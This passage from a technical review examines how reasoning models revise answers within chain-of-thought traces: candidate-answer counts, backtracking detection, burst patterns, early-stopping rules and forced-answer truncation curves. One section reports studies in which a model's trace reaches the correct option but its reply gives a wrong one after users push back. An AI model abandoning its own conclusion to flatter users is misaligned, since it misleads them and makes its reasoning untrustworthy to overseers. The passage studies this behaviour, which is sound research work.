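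Reinforcement learning had much the same effect as fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. The models' first candidate answers became 7.7 and 4.6 points more accurate, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Stopping at the first candidate

If the text after the first candidate adds so little, stopping there should not lose much. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read each trace as it grew and end it at the first line flagged as containing a candidate. This shortened the output by 29.9% on average and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

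They then added a second small model that read only the question and predicted whether its trace would contain a correction. If it predicted one, the trace could continue to its third candidate. With this addition, the output was 24.5% shorter and accuracy fell 2.9 points to 81.8%. Other settings shortened the output by 12% with a 1-point loss in accuracy, and by 40.7% with an 8.1-point loss.

The first part of the experiment also tests the counts, because it compares the accuracy of the extracted first candidates with that of runs that stopped there.

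| Problems | Extracted first candidate | Run stopped at first candidate | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| Average | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.7% |

The averages almost match, but only because differences between the benchmarks cancel out. On Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, the stopped runs did better than the extracted candidates. This would be expected if some "corrections" were changes of format, since a stopped model still writes its final answer in the required form. The small detector may also have missed some early candidates and stopped later than the larger judge would have. On the AIME problems, the stopped runs did worse, perhaps because the detector misclassified intermediate results as answers. Some of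 these gaps are close to sampling error, so the explanations are tentative.

### Per transition or per trace

Even if over 90% of reflections confirm the previous answer, more than 10% of traces can still change their answer, because a trace can contain several reflections. For example, 100 traces with eight candidate answers each have seven transitions per trace, or 700 in total. If 13 traces change their answer once and the rest never do, only 1.9% of transitions are changes, although 13% of traces contain one.

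The rate per transition also depends on how often the model restates an answer. If the same 100 traces contained 16 candidates each, with the same number of answer changes, there would be 1,500 transitions and the rate would fall to 0.9%. The rate also falls if the judge records more restatements.

In Kang and colleagues' pool, Qwen3-8B traces averaged about five candidate answers, and so about four transitions between answers. If 10% of those transitions changed the answer, there would be 0.4 changes per trace, and up to 40% of traces could contain a change. The true share is probably well below that, but the published percentage alone isn't enough to rule out 40%.

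Cheng and colleagues measured the share of traces that state only one distinct answer. They ran three 32-billion-parameter models on AIME 2026, GSM8K (school word problems), OMEGA-500 (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects, with up to ten options). They used up to 200 prompts from each set and sampled four traces per prompt at temperature 0.6. Between 84% and 89% of traces stated only one distinct answer, and the average trace stated an answer about 6 to 10 times, counting repeats.

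Their table doesn't include the number of changed transitions, but a trace with two distinct answers changes its answer at least once, and one with three or more changes it at least twice.

| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Candidates per trace | Transitions in total | Least possible share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 10.2 | 29,495 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.3% | 6.9 | 18,729 | 2.3% |
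| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 87.6% | 5.7 | 14,207 | 3.3% |

Olmo has the most traces with a changed answer, but it restates its answers so often that it also has the lowest minimum rate of change per transition. The choice of denominator could therefore reverse the order of the models. Someone who wants to know how often a model changes its answer should count traces. The rate per transition is useful for deciding whether to let the model continue after it has stated an answer.

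Pooling transitions also gives more weight to traces with many candidates. In Cheng and colleagues' data, these are disproportionately the traces whose answer changed. Olmo's traces averaged 8.6 candidates when they stated one answer and 16.8 when they stated two. In Kang and colleagues' data, traces with many candidates often come from easy problems. Six of the eight models stated more candidates per trace on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME. Mistral's Magistral-Small, for example, stated 9.3 on MATH-500 and about 4 on AIME.

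Within a model, the share of traces in which the stated answer changes also varies by task. For Olmo it was 21% on GPQA-Diamond and 5% on AIME 2026, so harder mathematics doesn't necessarily lead to more stated changes.

Dropping unfinished traces can bias this count, just as it can bias a table of final answers. Cheng and colleagues kept only traces that reached an answer within 32,768 tokens, which removed about 290 of 3,312 rollouts for the DeepSeek distillation. A model that keeps switching between answers is especially likely to run out of tokens, so the removed traces may well contain more changes than the ones kept. If every removed trace contained a change of answer, the share of traces with more than one answer would be 20% instead of 12%.

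### Changes before the first candidate

Stated answers give no information about the part of the trace before the first candidate answer, which is usually the longest part. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote 12,254 tokens on average before its first candidate and 3,705 after it. On MATH-500 the two parts were about equal, at 2,522 and 2,345 tokens.

In that first stretch, a model may choose a method, run into a contradiction and start again with another. If it never states an answer, the count records no change. In the base-16 example from the first section, switching to the decimal conversion decided the outcome, but the count would include the switch only if the model had already stated 20 as its answer.

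This limits what we can conclude about precommitment from the results. If a trace states one answer eight times, the model probably didn't need the last seven statements to reach it, but it may still have needed everything before the first. The fine-tuning results suggest that most of the gains from training appear in that earlier part. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions at every step, it kept the same answer throughout in only about half of examples, so some changes probably never appear as stated answers.

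### When the final answer departs from the trace

The count also assumes that the last candidate in the trace is the answer the user receives, which is a safe assumption under ordinary conditions. When Kang and colleagues cut traces at a candidate and asked for the final answer, it differed from that candidate in less than 0.5% of cases. But all the traces they tested repeatedly stated the right answer, so the two may differ more often when a model is switching between answers.

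When a user pushes back, a model's reply can give a different answer from the one its trace reached. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times in the same conversation. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer, but no new evidence. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B had correctly chosen option C. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded C again, but its reply gave D.

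Li and colleagues measured how often a trace ends on the right answer when the reply gives a wrong one. A judge read each trace without the question or the correct answer and reported which option the trace settled on. They applied this to the first wrong reply on every question that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong under pressure. For Qwen3-32B, the trace ended on the right answer in 50.7% of these cases on a general-knowledge set and in 50.0% on MMLU-Pro. With the reasoning mode off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. On GSM8K, where the answer is the last step of the arithmetic, the share was 32%, though from only 25 cases. These figures cover only replies that turned wrong under pressure, so they don't show how often traces and answers disagree in general.

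An independent judge, GPT-4o, read 100 of the traces that Li and colleagues had classed as right but followed by a wrong reply. It named the same option as the first judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option in one. However, both judges read the same shortened traces, which Li and colleagues had cut to 6,000 characters, roughly 1,500 tokens. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, both judges would have missed any late change of answer, which would then have looked like a mismatch between the trace and the reply.

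A separate test makes that less likely to explain the whole result. Li and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B right after its trace and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the correct letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. In those cases the model still agreed with its trace when the trace ended but gave a different letter in its reply, so the change presumably happened in the text of the reply. Li and colleagues attribute the change to the user's suggestion of a wrong option, because the mismatches were concentrated where the user had made one. That can't account for the exchange above, in which the user only asked whether the model was sure.

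The last stated answer and the final answer therefore need separate columns in the data, and the step between them counts as one more transition. Overwriting the final answer with the trace's conclusion is risky. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite mismatched replies to agree with the trace, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge set and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. By then the traces mentioned both the right option and the user's wrong one, and the rewritten replies often adopted the wrong one.

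## Identifying backtracking and telling repair from repeated reversal

Backtracking is any passage in which the model retracts, rechecks or abandons something it wrote earlier in the trace, whether or not the answer changes. Counting candidate answers therefore misses the revisions a model makes before it reaches an answer. Published rates of backtracking range from about 1% of traces to nearly all of them, because researchers detect it in such different ways.

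### One passage, several labels

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) includes an excerpt from a Qwen3-8B trace that shows how much the method matters. The task is to find the smallest whole number m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². The model tries numbers of the form 2 + 17t and derives an equation for t.

| What the model writes (paraphrased) | Cue words | Severity score |
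|---|---|---|
| The right-hand side must be divisible by 17, so check that | 0 | 15 |
| It is −16, which isn't divisible by 17, so is there no solution? | 0 | 60 |
| That contradicts a theorem | 0 | 60 |
| "Wait, wait", the error may be in the first steps | 2 | 70 |
| "Hold on", the theorem guarantees a solution, so the mistake must be in the expansion | 1 | 60 |

The cue-word column counts matches with a fixed list of phrases from *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026). The severity scores come from Rezazadeh and Davoodi, who had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, classify each line of its own traces as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. They used the model's confidence in "backtracking", from 0 to 100, as the severity score. Higher scores tended to go with explicit reconsideration and contradiction, but a model can be certain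 that a trivial recheck is a backtrack, so a high score doesn't always mean a severe backtrack.

The passage contains three backtracks in two lines if we count them by cue words. If we count them by severity, it contains four at a threshold of 50 and one at a threshold of 70. Counting changed candidate answers would give zero, because the model hasn't proposed an answer yet.

Another method labels each backtrack by how much of the reasoning it reopens. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) found backtracks by the opening words of sentences, such as "wait, let me", and used a second model to judge their scope. Of 1,294 backtracks on GPQA questions, 85.4% were local, meaning the model rechecked one calculation or fact and kept its method. Another 12.8% reopened a sub-problem, and 1.6% abandoned the overall strategy. The passage above would probably count as local.

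None of these labels shows whether the backtracking worked. The right-hand side should have been −17, but the model had left out the "+ 1". Its final answer, 134, satisfies the divisibility condition, but the correct answer is the smaller solution, 110. So the model apparently repaired the slip, and the trace failed because it didn't find the smaller solution.

### Why cue words overcount

A single hesitation can contain several cue words, and many rechecks confirm the earlier result. Some cues also appear where nothing is being revised. The chemistry list includes "rather than" and "instead of", so a sentence about a reagent attacking one atom rather than another counts as a revision. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* calls its count a surface measure and uses it only to compare conditions, since nobody had checked it against hand labels.

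d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, compared a cue-word detector with a stricter judge. Both looked at MATH-500 traces by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, sampled at temperature 0.7. The cue words flagged 1.2% of traces. The judge, which also required a material change in the reasoning, flagged 0.3%.

Traces without a cue word were right 30% of the time, compared with 26% for traces with one and 16% for traces the judge flagged. If all the flagged traces contained a cue word, the other traces with cue words were right about 29% of the time, almost as often as traces without one. Cue words alone were therefore nearly useless for predicting errors.

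Searching for cue words can also miss real revisions. In the addition trace from the first section, the model writes "That isn't 160" and finds its mistake without using any phrase on the chemistry list.

### What the judge is told to look for

A language model acting as judge can read the passage around a cue, but its labels depend on its instructions. Under the prompt in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), suspecting an error and double-checking a step counts as backtracking. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) accepts "Hold on, let me re-read the problem". In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), the judge is told to ignore minor arithmetic errors and report only significant departures from the earlier path. That judge would probably reject the passage about 17², and the other two would probably accept it.

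The judge's instructions can also influence the rate it reports. The 2025 prompt tells the judge to expect backtracking in only 10% of solutions. The prompt that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used ends with "Be conservative; these events are rare", and their software recorded "no shift" whenever the judge was unsure. Their finding that shifts are rare partly results from these choices.

They compared their judge, GPT-4o, with six volunteers on 20 traces, and it matched the majority verdict on 18. The volunteers agreed with each other only 70% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The volunteers' instructions required a switch of method, while the judge could also accept a corrected hypothesis or a resolved contradiction. The judge's high agreement with the majority therefore doesn't establish what counts as a shift.

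The pipeline also depended on cue words to select traces for the judge. To check for missed shifts, annotators read 100 responses without cue words and found no shifts. The table in the second section shows that the true rate among such responses could still be 3%, about as high as the rate the judge reported for mathematics overall.

### How often models change course

The main experiment in *The Illusion of Insight* covered more than a million traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them every 50 training steps. At each checkpoint they sampled eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures between 0 and 0.7. They tested the smallest model on cryptic crosswords, MATH-500 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and the larger two only on MATH-500.

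Across all models, 6.3% of traces contained a shift. The smallest model's results varied a lot by task.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shifts didn't become more frequent or more helpful as training went on. On mathematics, shifted traces were less accurate at every temperature. On crosswords, they were more accurate at low temperatures but less accurate at 0.7.

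d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for genuine "Aha!" moments, in which a model that had consistently failed a problem starts solving it more often in traces that contain a shift. On mathematics, under 1% of pairs of problem and checkpoint met their definition at any temperature.

These results apply mainly to short traces. The prompt limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens, and the judge read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace. With these prompts, DeepSeek-R1 solved 51% to 54% of MATH-500, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 97% in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The format probably kept R1 from reasoning at its usual length. The paper also gives conflicting rates for how often R1 shifted on MATH-500, with at most 0.25% of traces in the main text and about 5% in the tables.

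*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (ICLR 2026) measures backtracking per chunk of a trace, rather than per trace. An automated labeller found backtracking in 3% to 10% of chunks, and these chunks tended to occur consecutively. As with changes of answer, a large share of traces can contain a backtrack even if the rate per chunk is low.

Backtracking was also partly predictable. Predictions from surface features of the text scored up to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, and probes on the model's activations did better. At a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate, a probe caught up to 47% of backtracks one step before they began. If 5% of chunks backtrack, about one in three alarms at that threshold would be correct. A predictable backtrack may not reflect real doubt, as the later section on activations discusses.

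### Isolated repairs and bursts

Rezazadeh and Davoodi asked whether the arrangement of backtracks distinguishes useful repairs from unproductive ones. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B on each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, at temperature 0.6. The traces averaged about 9,000 words. On the 2024 problems 73.2% of traces were correct, and on the 2025 problems 64.5% were.

Each non-empty line received a severity score, and a line at or above a chosen threshold counted as a backtrack. Two successive backtracks belonged to the same burst if they started no more than 500 words apart. In a trace with backtracks starting at words 900, 4,000, 4,300 and 4,700, the first is isolated and the other three form one burst, even though the last starts 700 words after the second.

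At middle severity thresholds (20 to 40), almost every trace backtracks at least once. On AIME 2024, 93% to 96% of correct traces and more than 99% of wrong ones did. The first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, so an early repair is compatible with a correct answer.

The difference between correct and wrong traces was largest near the end. Rezazadeh and Davoodi divided each trace into 20 equal parts and measured the chance that a line in each part was a backtrack. In the last part of AIME 2024 traces, the chance was 0.04 to 0.05 for correct traces and 0.21 to 0.25 for wrong ones, depending on the threshold. On AIME 2025, it was about 0.03 for correct traces and 0.13 to 0.15 for wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained more bursts, averaging 4.7 to 4.8 on AIME 2024 compared with 1.8 to 1.9 for correct ones. Bursts contained 92% to 93%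 of the backtracks in wrong traces and 70% to 73% of those in correct traces.

Trace length accounts for some of this. On AIME 2024, the median correct trace had about 5,800 words and the median wrong one 14,900. Relative to those lengths, the first backtrack came later in correct traces (about a third of the way through) than in wrong ones (about a fifth), although it came earlier in word count. Short traces also can't have late first backtracks. Dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives about 0.33 bursts per 1,000 words in correct traces and 0.32 in wrong ones, so the wrong traces had more bursts mostly because they were longer. The comparison is rough because closely spaced backtracks merge into a single burst, which lowers the count.

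The late backtracking rate is better evidence because it is measured per line and compares traces at the same relative position. But a few traces that hit a token limit could still raise it, since they would end mid-revision and be counted as wrong.

The paper reports the same pattern in 11 further pairs of model and dataset, one of which is the AIME 2025 half of the main sample. The others add Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B, GPQA-Diamond and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. In every pair, wrong traces were longer and had more bursts, at both thresholds tested and with burst gaps of 250, 500 and 1,000 words. But the 72 comparisons aren't independent, and length affects all of them. At the threshold of 20, wrong traces didn't have noticeably more bursts per 1,000 words in any pair. Each model also scored its own traces, and Qwen3.5-9B gave hardly any scores in the middle of the scale, so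 a threshold of 50 doesn't mean the same thing for each model.

### A rule for stopping early

Rezazadeh and Davoodi turned these patterns into a rule for abandoning traces that are likely to fail. After 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 12,000 words, a logistic regression estimates the chance that the trace will end in a wrong answer. Its inputs are the rate of backtracks so far, how tightly they cluster, and the positions of the first severe backtrack and the first burst. The rule drops the trace if the estimate exceeds a cutoff. At 2,000 words it also requires at least two backtracks, so that one early repair doesn't end a trace.

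They fitted the rule on other problems and replayed it over finished traces. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for the traces each method kept. Without a filter, accuracy was 73.2%.

| Words read | Dropped by the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy using only the backtrack rate | Accuracy with a length cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.6% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 45.7% |
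| 8,000 | 42.7% | 73.9% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| 12,000 | 26.8% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 80.6% |

The paper emphasises the rule's large advantage over a length cap at 2,000 to 8,000 words. But a cap keeps only traces that finish within the limit, and almost none finish within 2,000 words. Problems with no surviving trace seem to count as failures, so a short cap is a weak baseline. Compared with no filter, the rule gained almost nothing at 2,000 words while dropping a fifth of the traces, and it lost 5 points at 5,000 words. It helped at 12,000 words, but a length cap did slightly better.

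The backtrack rate alone did about as well as the full rule or better at every depth, and the paper notes that simple measures are competitive. Its statistical tests show that burst measures add some information to simpler counts, but for deciding when to stop a model, the gain is too small to justify labelling bursts.

### A first guess that conflicts with the working

Some rechecking may come from the model's immediate reaction to the question. In *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models answered each question 64 times without reasoning and then once with it. The experiment compared the immediate guesses with the reasoned answer, using the average absolute difference for numerical answers and the share of guesses that differed for multiple choice.

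Dang and colleagues then split the questions in half by this distance. The questions covered letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guess and the reasoning disagreed more. In one example, R1 guesses that a word contains a letter twice, works out that it appears three times, and then keeps rechecking.

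A model's immediate guess seems to affect how long it reasons more than what it concludes. R1's most common guess was right on 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems, while its answer after reasoning was right on 76.7%. On such problems, an immediate guess is therefore weak evidence that the model settled on its answer before reasoning.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues checked for this by comparing how much the models wrote before first stating an answer, and found about the same length whether that answer was close or far off. This only partly addresses the concern, because two questions can take equally long to attempt while one is much easier to get wrong, and it would be sensible to recheck that one more often.

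They also ran two interventions on the 14-billion-parameter model. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had first stated an answer. The text it wrote after that point shrank by 31% to 54%, and accuracy changed little. This shows that access to the question prolongs the rechecking, but a model can't check its answer against a missing question, whatever its first guess was. In the second, they trained the model to have right or wrong first impressions. Wrong ones lengthened its reasoning and right ones shortened it, which is more direct evidence for their explanation.

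### Whether backtracking causes errors

Studies often associate backtracking with errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* evaluated ten reasoning models and also found that more reviewing of earlier steps was associated with lower accuracy. Difficult problems could cause both, so the association doesn't show that backtracking causes errors.

The burst study pools problems when it compares correct and wrong traces, so difficulty could explain much of the gap it finds in late backtracking. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 95 of 100 traces and a hard one in 20 of 100. Suppose also that 5% of late lines are backtracks on the easy problem and 25% on the hard one, whether or not the trace is correct. Pooling the 200 traces then gives a late backtracking rate of 8.5% for correct traces and 23.8% for wrong ones. The study has 100 traces per problem, so its data could support a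 comparison within each problem.

Pooling the three tasks in *The Illusion of Insight* had a large effect on the comparison between traces with and without a shift. The smallest model's pooled accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without one, but about 83% of its shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether it shifted or not.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran regressions that compare traces of the same problem. On MATH-500, the accuracy gap between traces with and without a shift then fell from 18 to 8 points for the smallest model and from 38 to 8 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because the regression's average includes problems that the model always or never solves, where a shift can hardly change the predicted accuracy. The penalty on mathematics remained after the adjustment, while the crossword advantage was no longer distinguishable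 from zero.

Lee and colleagues compared 12 models' traces of the same problem. Using the share of backtracking passages to pick the correct trace from a pair with one correct and one wrong worked about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%, and 46% of the time on MATH-500. They also measured the balance between steps that advance the reasoning, such as drawing an inference, and reflective ones, such as backtracking and raising doubts. This balance distinguished correct from wrong traces fairly well on easy problems, with a score of 0.76, but its score on hard problems was 0.48, about chance.

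They take this to mean that reflection harms performance on easy problems. But we would expect the same result if reflection is a symptom of trouble, because on easy problems mainly the runs that have gone wrong struggle, while on hard problems nearly all runs do.

Even among traces of the same problem, backtracking may accompany wrong answers without causing them. A mistake in the second line gives the model more to correct later and makes a correct final answer less likely. The backtracking would then result from the mistake, and might even reduce its effect.

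In some models, reversals are associated with higher accuracy. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their internal activations without writing text. It counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps, another then led for at least three, and the second became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of runs, and those runs had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the wording of the question. The definition excludes runs that switch back to the first answer, so it selects for reversals that last.

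Experiments that change the amount of backtracking are more informative than correlations. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried their models again with an added sentence telling them to reconsider. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% for the smallest model and by 6 points for the larger Qwen model, but fell by 4 points for the Llama model. Prompted reconsideration can therefore help or hurt accuracy, and it may differ from unprompted backtracking.

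*Backtracking is Decorative* reports the opposite intervention, removing an internal signal that drives backtracking. This roughly halved the rate of backtracking without changing accuracy, in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning. Accuracy should have risen if backtracking were a major cause of errors, and fallen if it were essential for repairing them. Backtracking may have little effect, its benefits and harms may cancel out, or the half that remained may include the repairs that matter. An average over whole traces can't distinguish these possibilities, which is one reason to resample from individual backtracking sentences, as a later section describes.

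## Forcing an early answer at each point in the trace

Stated answers and backtracks appear only where the model happens to write them, but an experimenter can force an answer at any point, and at many points in the same trace. Plotting the forced answers against the share of the trace kept gives a truncation curve.

### The procedure

1. Sample a complete rollout and save its trace and answer.
2. Keep the trace up to a cut point and delete the rest.
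3. Close the thinking block with the marker that normally ends the model's trace.
4. Add a suffix that leads straight into an answer. Scalena and colleagues use "Therefore, the final answer is" followed by the opening of an answer box.
5. Record the model's answer, then return to step 2 with the next cut point.

Forcing an early answer takes little compute because the server can reuse its stored calculations for the text before the cut. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) used about 48 tokens per forced answer on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. At that rate, forcing an answer after every sentence of a 144-sentence trace takes about 7,000 tokens, compared with 30 million for generating 100 continuations from each sentence.

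Most studies record only the model's most likely answer, so a 51/49 split between two answers looks the same as a 99/1 split. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the option letters give the whole distribution in one step. The distribution is harder to measure for longer answers, because the probability of the first token isn't the probability of the whole answer. In the addition example, all four options begin with 1, so a model that writes numbers digit by digit will give that first token almost all the probability, whichever total it favours. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which two different answers shared a first token, about 9% on average. Sampling the forced answer 20 times avoids the problem but takes more compute.

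### What to compare the forced answer with

An accuracy curve shows how many forced answers are correct, while an agreement curve shows how many match the answer the model gave after its full trace. Agreement tests precommitment more directly, because a model can commit to a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, a model scored only 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but in 39% of traces the forced answer was the same at every cut, including the one before any reasoning. An accuracy curve would have stayed low whether or not the answers changed.

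When rollouts from the same prompt end in different answers, an answer forced before any reasoning can't match the final answer every time. If 60% of rollouts end in X and 40% in Y, and the model always gives X without reasoning, the agreement curve starts at 60%. No other immediate answer would match more often, and the remaining 40% reflects sampling during the trace.

It also matters which final answer the forced answers are compared with. Scalena and colleagues compare each one with the answer forced after the full trace, so their agreement is 100% at the end by construction. Comparing with the natural answer instead also tests the suffix, because if the two often differ even after the full trace, the suffix is changing the result.

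### Wording the suffix

The suffix should end where the answer begins. For multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses a suffix that opens a formatted reply and stops just before the option letter. For tool use, the suffix opens a tool call and stops just before the tool's name.

If the suffix leaves room for more text, the model may keep reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) compared suffixes that opened the answer box with ones that left the model free to write. After a very early cut, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning in the answer section when free to do so, while gpt-oss-20b gave only the answer. Forcing the distilled model to answer without opening the box therefore allows extra reasoning, which makes the early part of the curve too high.

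Forcing the model to answer directly in a box can cause the opposite error. On MATH-500, the same model was more accurate after a complete trace when it could write freely than when it was forced to start with the box. In one problem about multiplying polynomials, the model recalled the method in its trace but did the multiplication only in the answer section. A forced box prevents that step even when the experimenter keeps the entire trace.

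Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, concluded that the forcing text matters little. When a cut trace also produced an answer without that text, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. The remaining 14.3% is large compared with some of the effects under study, such as the about 3.4% of traces in the same experiments that had a correct forced answer early on and a wrong answer at the end.

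### Where to cut

Cutting the trace after each sentence gives the most detail and avoids stopping the model mid-phrase. Cutting at fixed shares of the trace, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, lets the experimenter average results across traces of different lengths, but half of one trace may be 500 tokens and half of another 10,000.

Forcing answers at fixed token counts introduces a subtler error, because short traces finish and drop out of the average. Suppose six of ten traces are on easy problems and four are on hard ones. At 1,000 tokens all ten are unfinished, and the forced answers are correct on all six easy problems and one hard problem. The easy traces finish by 2,000 tokens, and at 3,000 two of the four hard traces have correct forced answers. Accuracy among unfinished traces falls from 70% to 50%, although no answer got worse.

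Zhou and colleagues compared the same traces at two lengths to separate the change in accuracy of traces that kept running from the effect of finished traces dropping out of the average. For a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Traces still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished traces, which were mostly correct, lowered the average by 16.8. The same pattern held in all ten of their settings in which accuracy among unfinished traces declined. Keeping finished traces in the average, scored by their final answers, avoids the problem.

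Widely spaced cuts also miss short traces. Lorup cut the traces every 2,048 tokens and forced no answers within 1,024 tokens of the end, so 402 of the 3,551 traces from Qwen3.5-9B had no forced answer.

### The no-reasoning baseline

The 0% point of the curve comes from the answer the model gives when its thinking block is empty. Without it, a score of 50% a quarter of the way through the trace is hard to interpret, because the model might have scored 50% before writing anything. This baseline should use the same suffix as every other cut. Switching off a model's reasoning mode isn't a substitute, since the Qwen models in Althoubi's experiment still wrote out their working with the mode off.

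### Reading a truncation curve

Suppose 100 traces give this invented agreement curve.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final answer | 40% | 55% | 80% | 96% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines, the average height of the curve is the mean of the midpoints of its four segments:

(47.5 + 67.5 + 88 + 98) / 4 = 75.25%

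The area over the curve is the remaining 24.75%, or about 0.25. This is the average share of the trace during which the forced answer differs from the final one. Here, 60 traces start with a forced answer that differs from the final one. If the forced answer never changes in the other 40, it differs from the final answer for about 41% of the length of those 60 traces, on average.

A flat curve near the top means the forced answer matched the final answer from the start, so the model probably didn't need the trace to reach it. A steep rise means the text in that stretch changed the model's answer. If the rise comes early, the answer was already settled for most of the trace, whereas a rise at the end means the model needed nearly all of its working.

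The area alone can't distinguish these shapes. If agreement stays at 75% until the last sentence and then jumps to 100%, the area is also about 0.25, but a quarter of the traces depended on their last sentence and the reasoning in the rest didn't change the answer. Averaging also smooths the curve. If every trace switches to its final answer in a single sentence, but at a different point in each, the average still rises gradually. The next section covers locating the switch in individual traces, including the commitment boundary.

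### Where the method came from

Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 as "early answering". They used a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and sampled 100 reasoning traces per question. The reasoning averaged four sentences and was part of an ordinary reply, so the model was not a reasoning model in today's sense. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, asked in a new turn for the single most likely answer, and recorded the probability the model gave each option letter.

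| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
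| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

LogiQA shows why agreement and accuracy need separate curves. Reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the task had the second-largest area, so reasoning must have changed many answers, about as many for the worse as for the better. On HellaSwag, reasoning affected the answers and lowered accuracy.

Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the gain from reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute over. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against useful information being hidden in the phrasing.

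To compare model sizes, "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" used only the 0% point, where the model answers without any reasoning, and measured how often that answer matched the one given after full reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the two answers matched more often in larger models and on easier sums.

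A four-sentence trace has only five cut points, and its last sentence nearly always states the answer, so most of the curve's shape comes from three or four readings. Reasoning models can produce traces of over a hundred sentences, which give far more detail. Many of these traces contain checks and retractions, so the forced answer can change from its final value to another and back again. The traces also end with an explicit marker, which experimenters can insert early to stop the thinking without asking a new question.

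### How much accuracy survives a cut

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, applied the test to a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, where full traces averaged about 2,391 tokens. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and inserted a cue that the model had enough information to give the final answer. They measured how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

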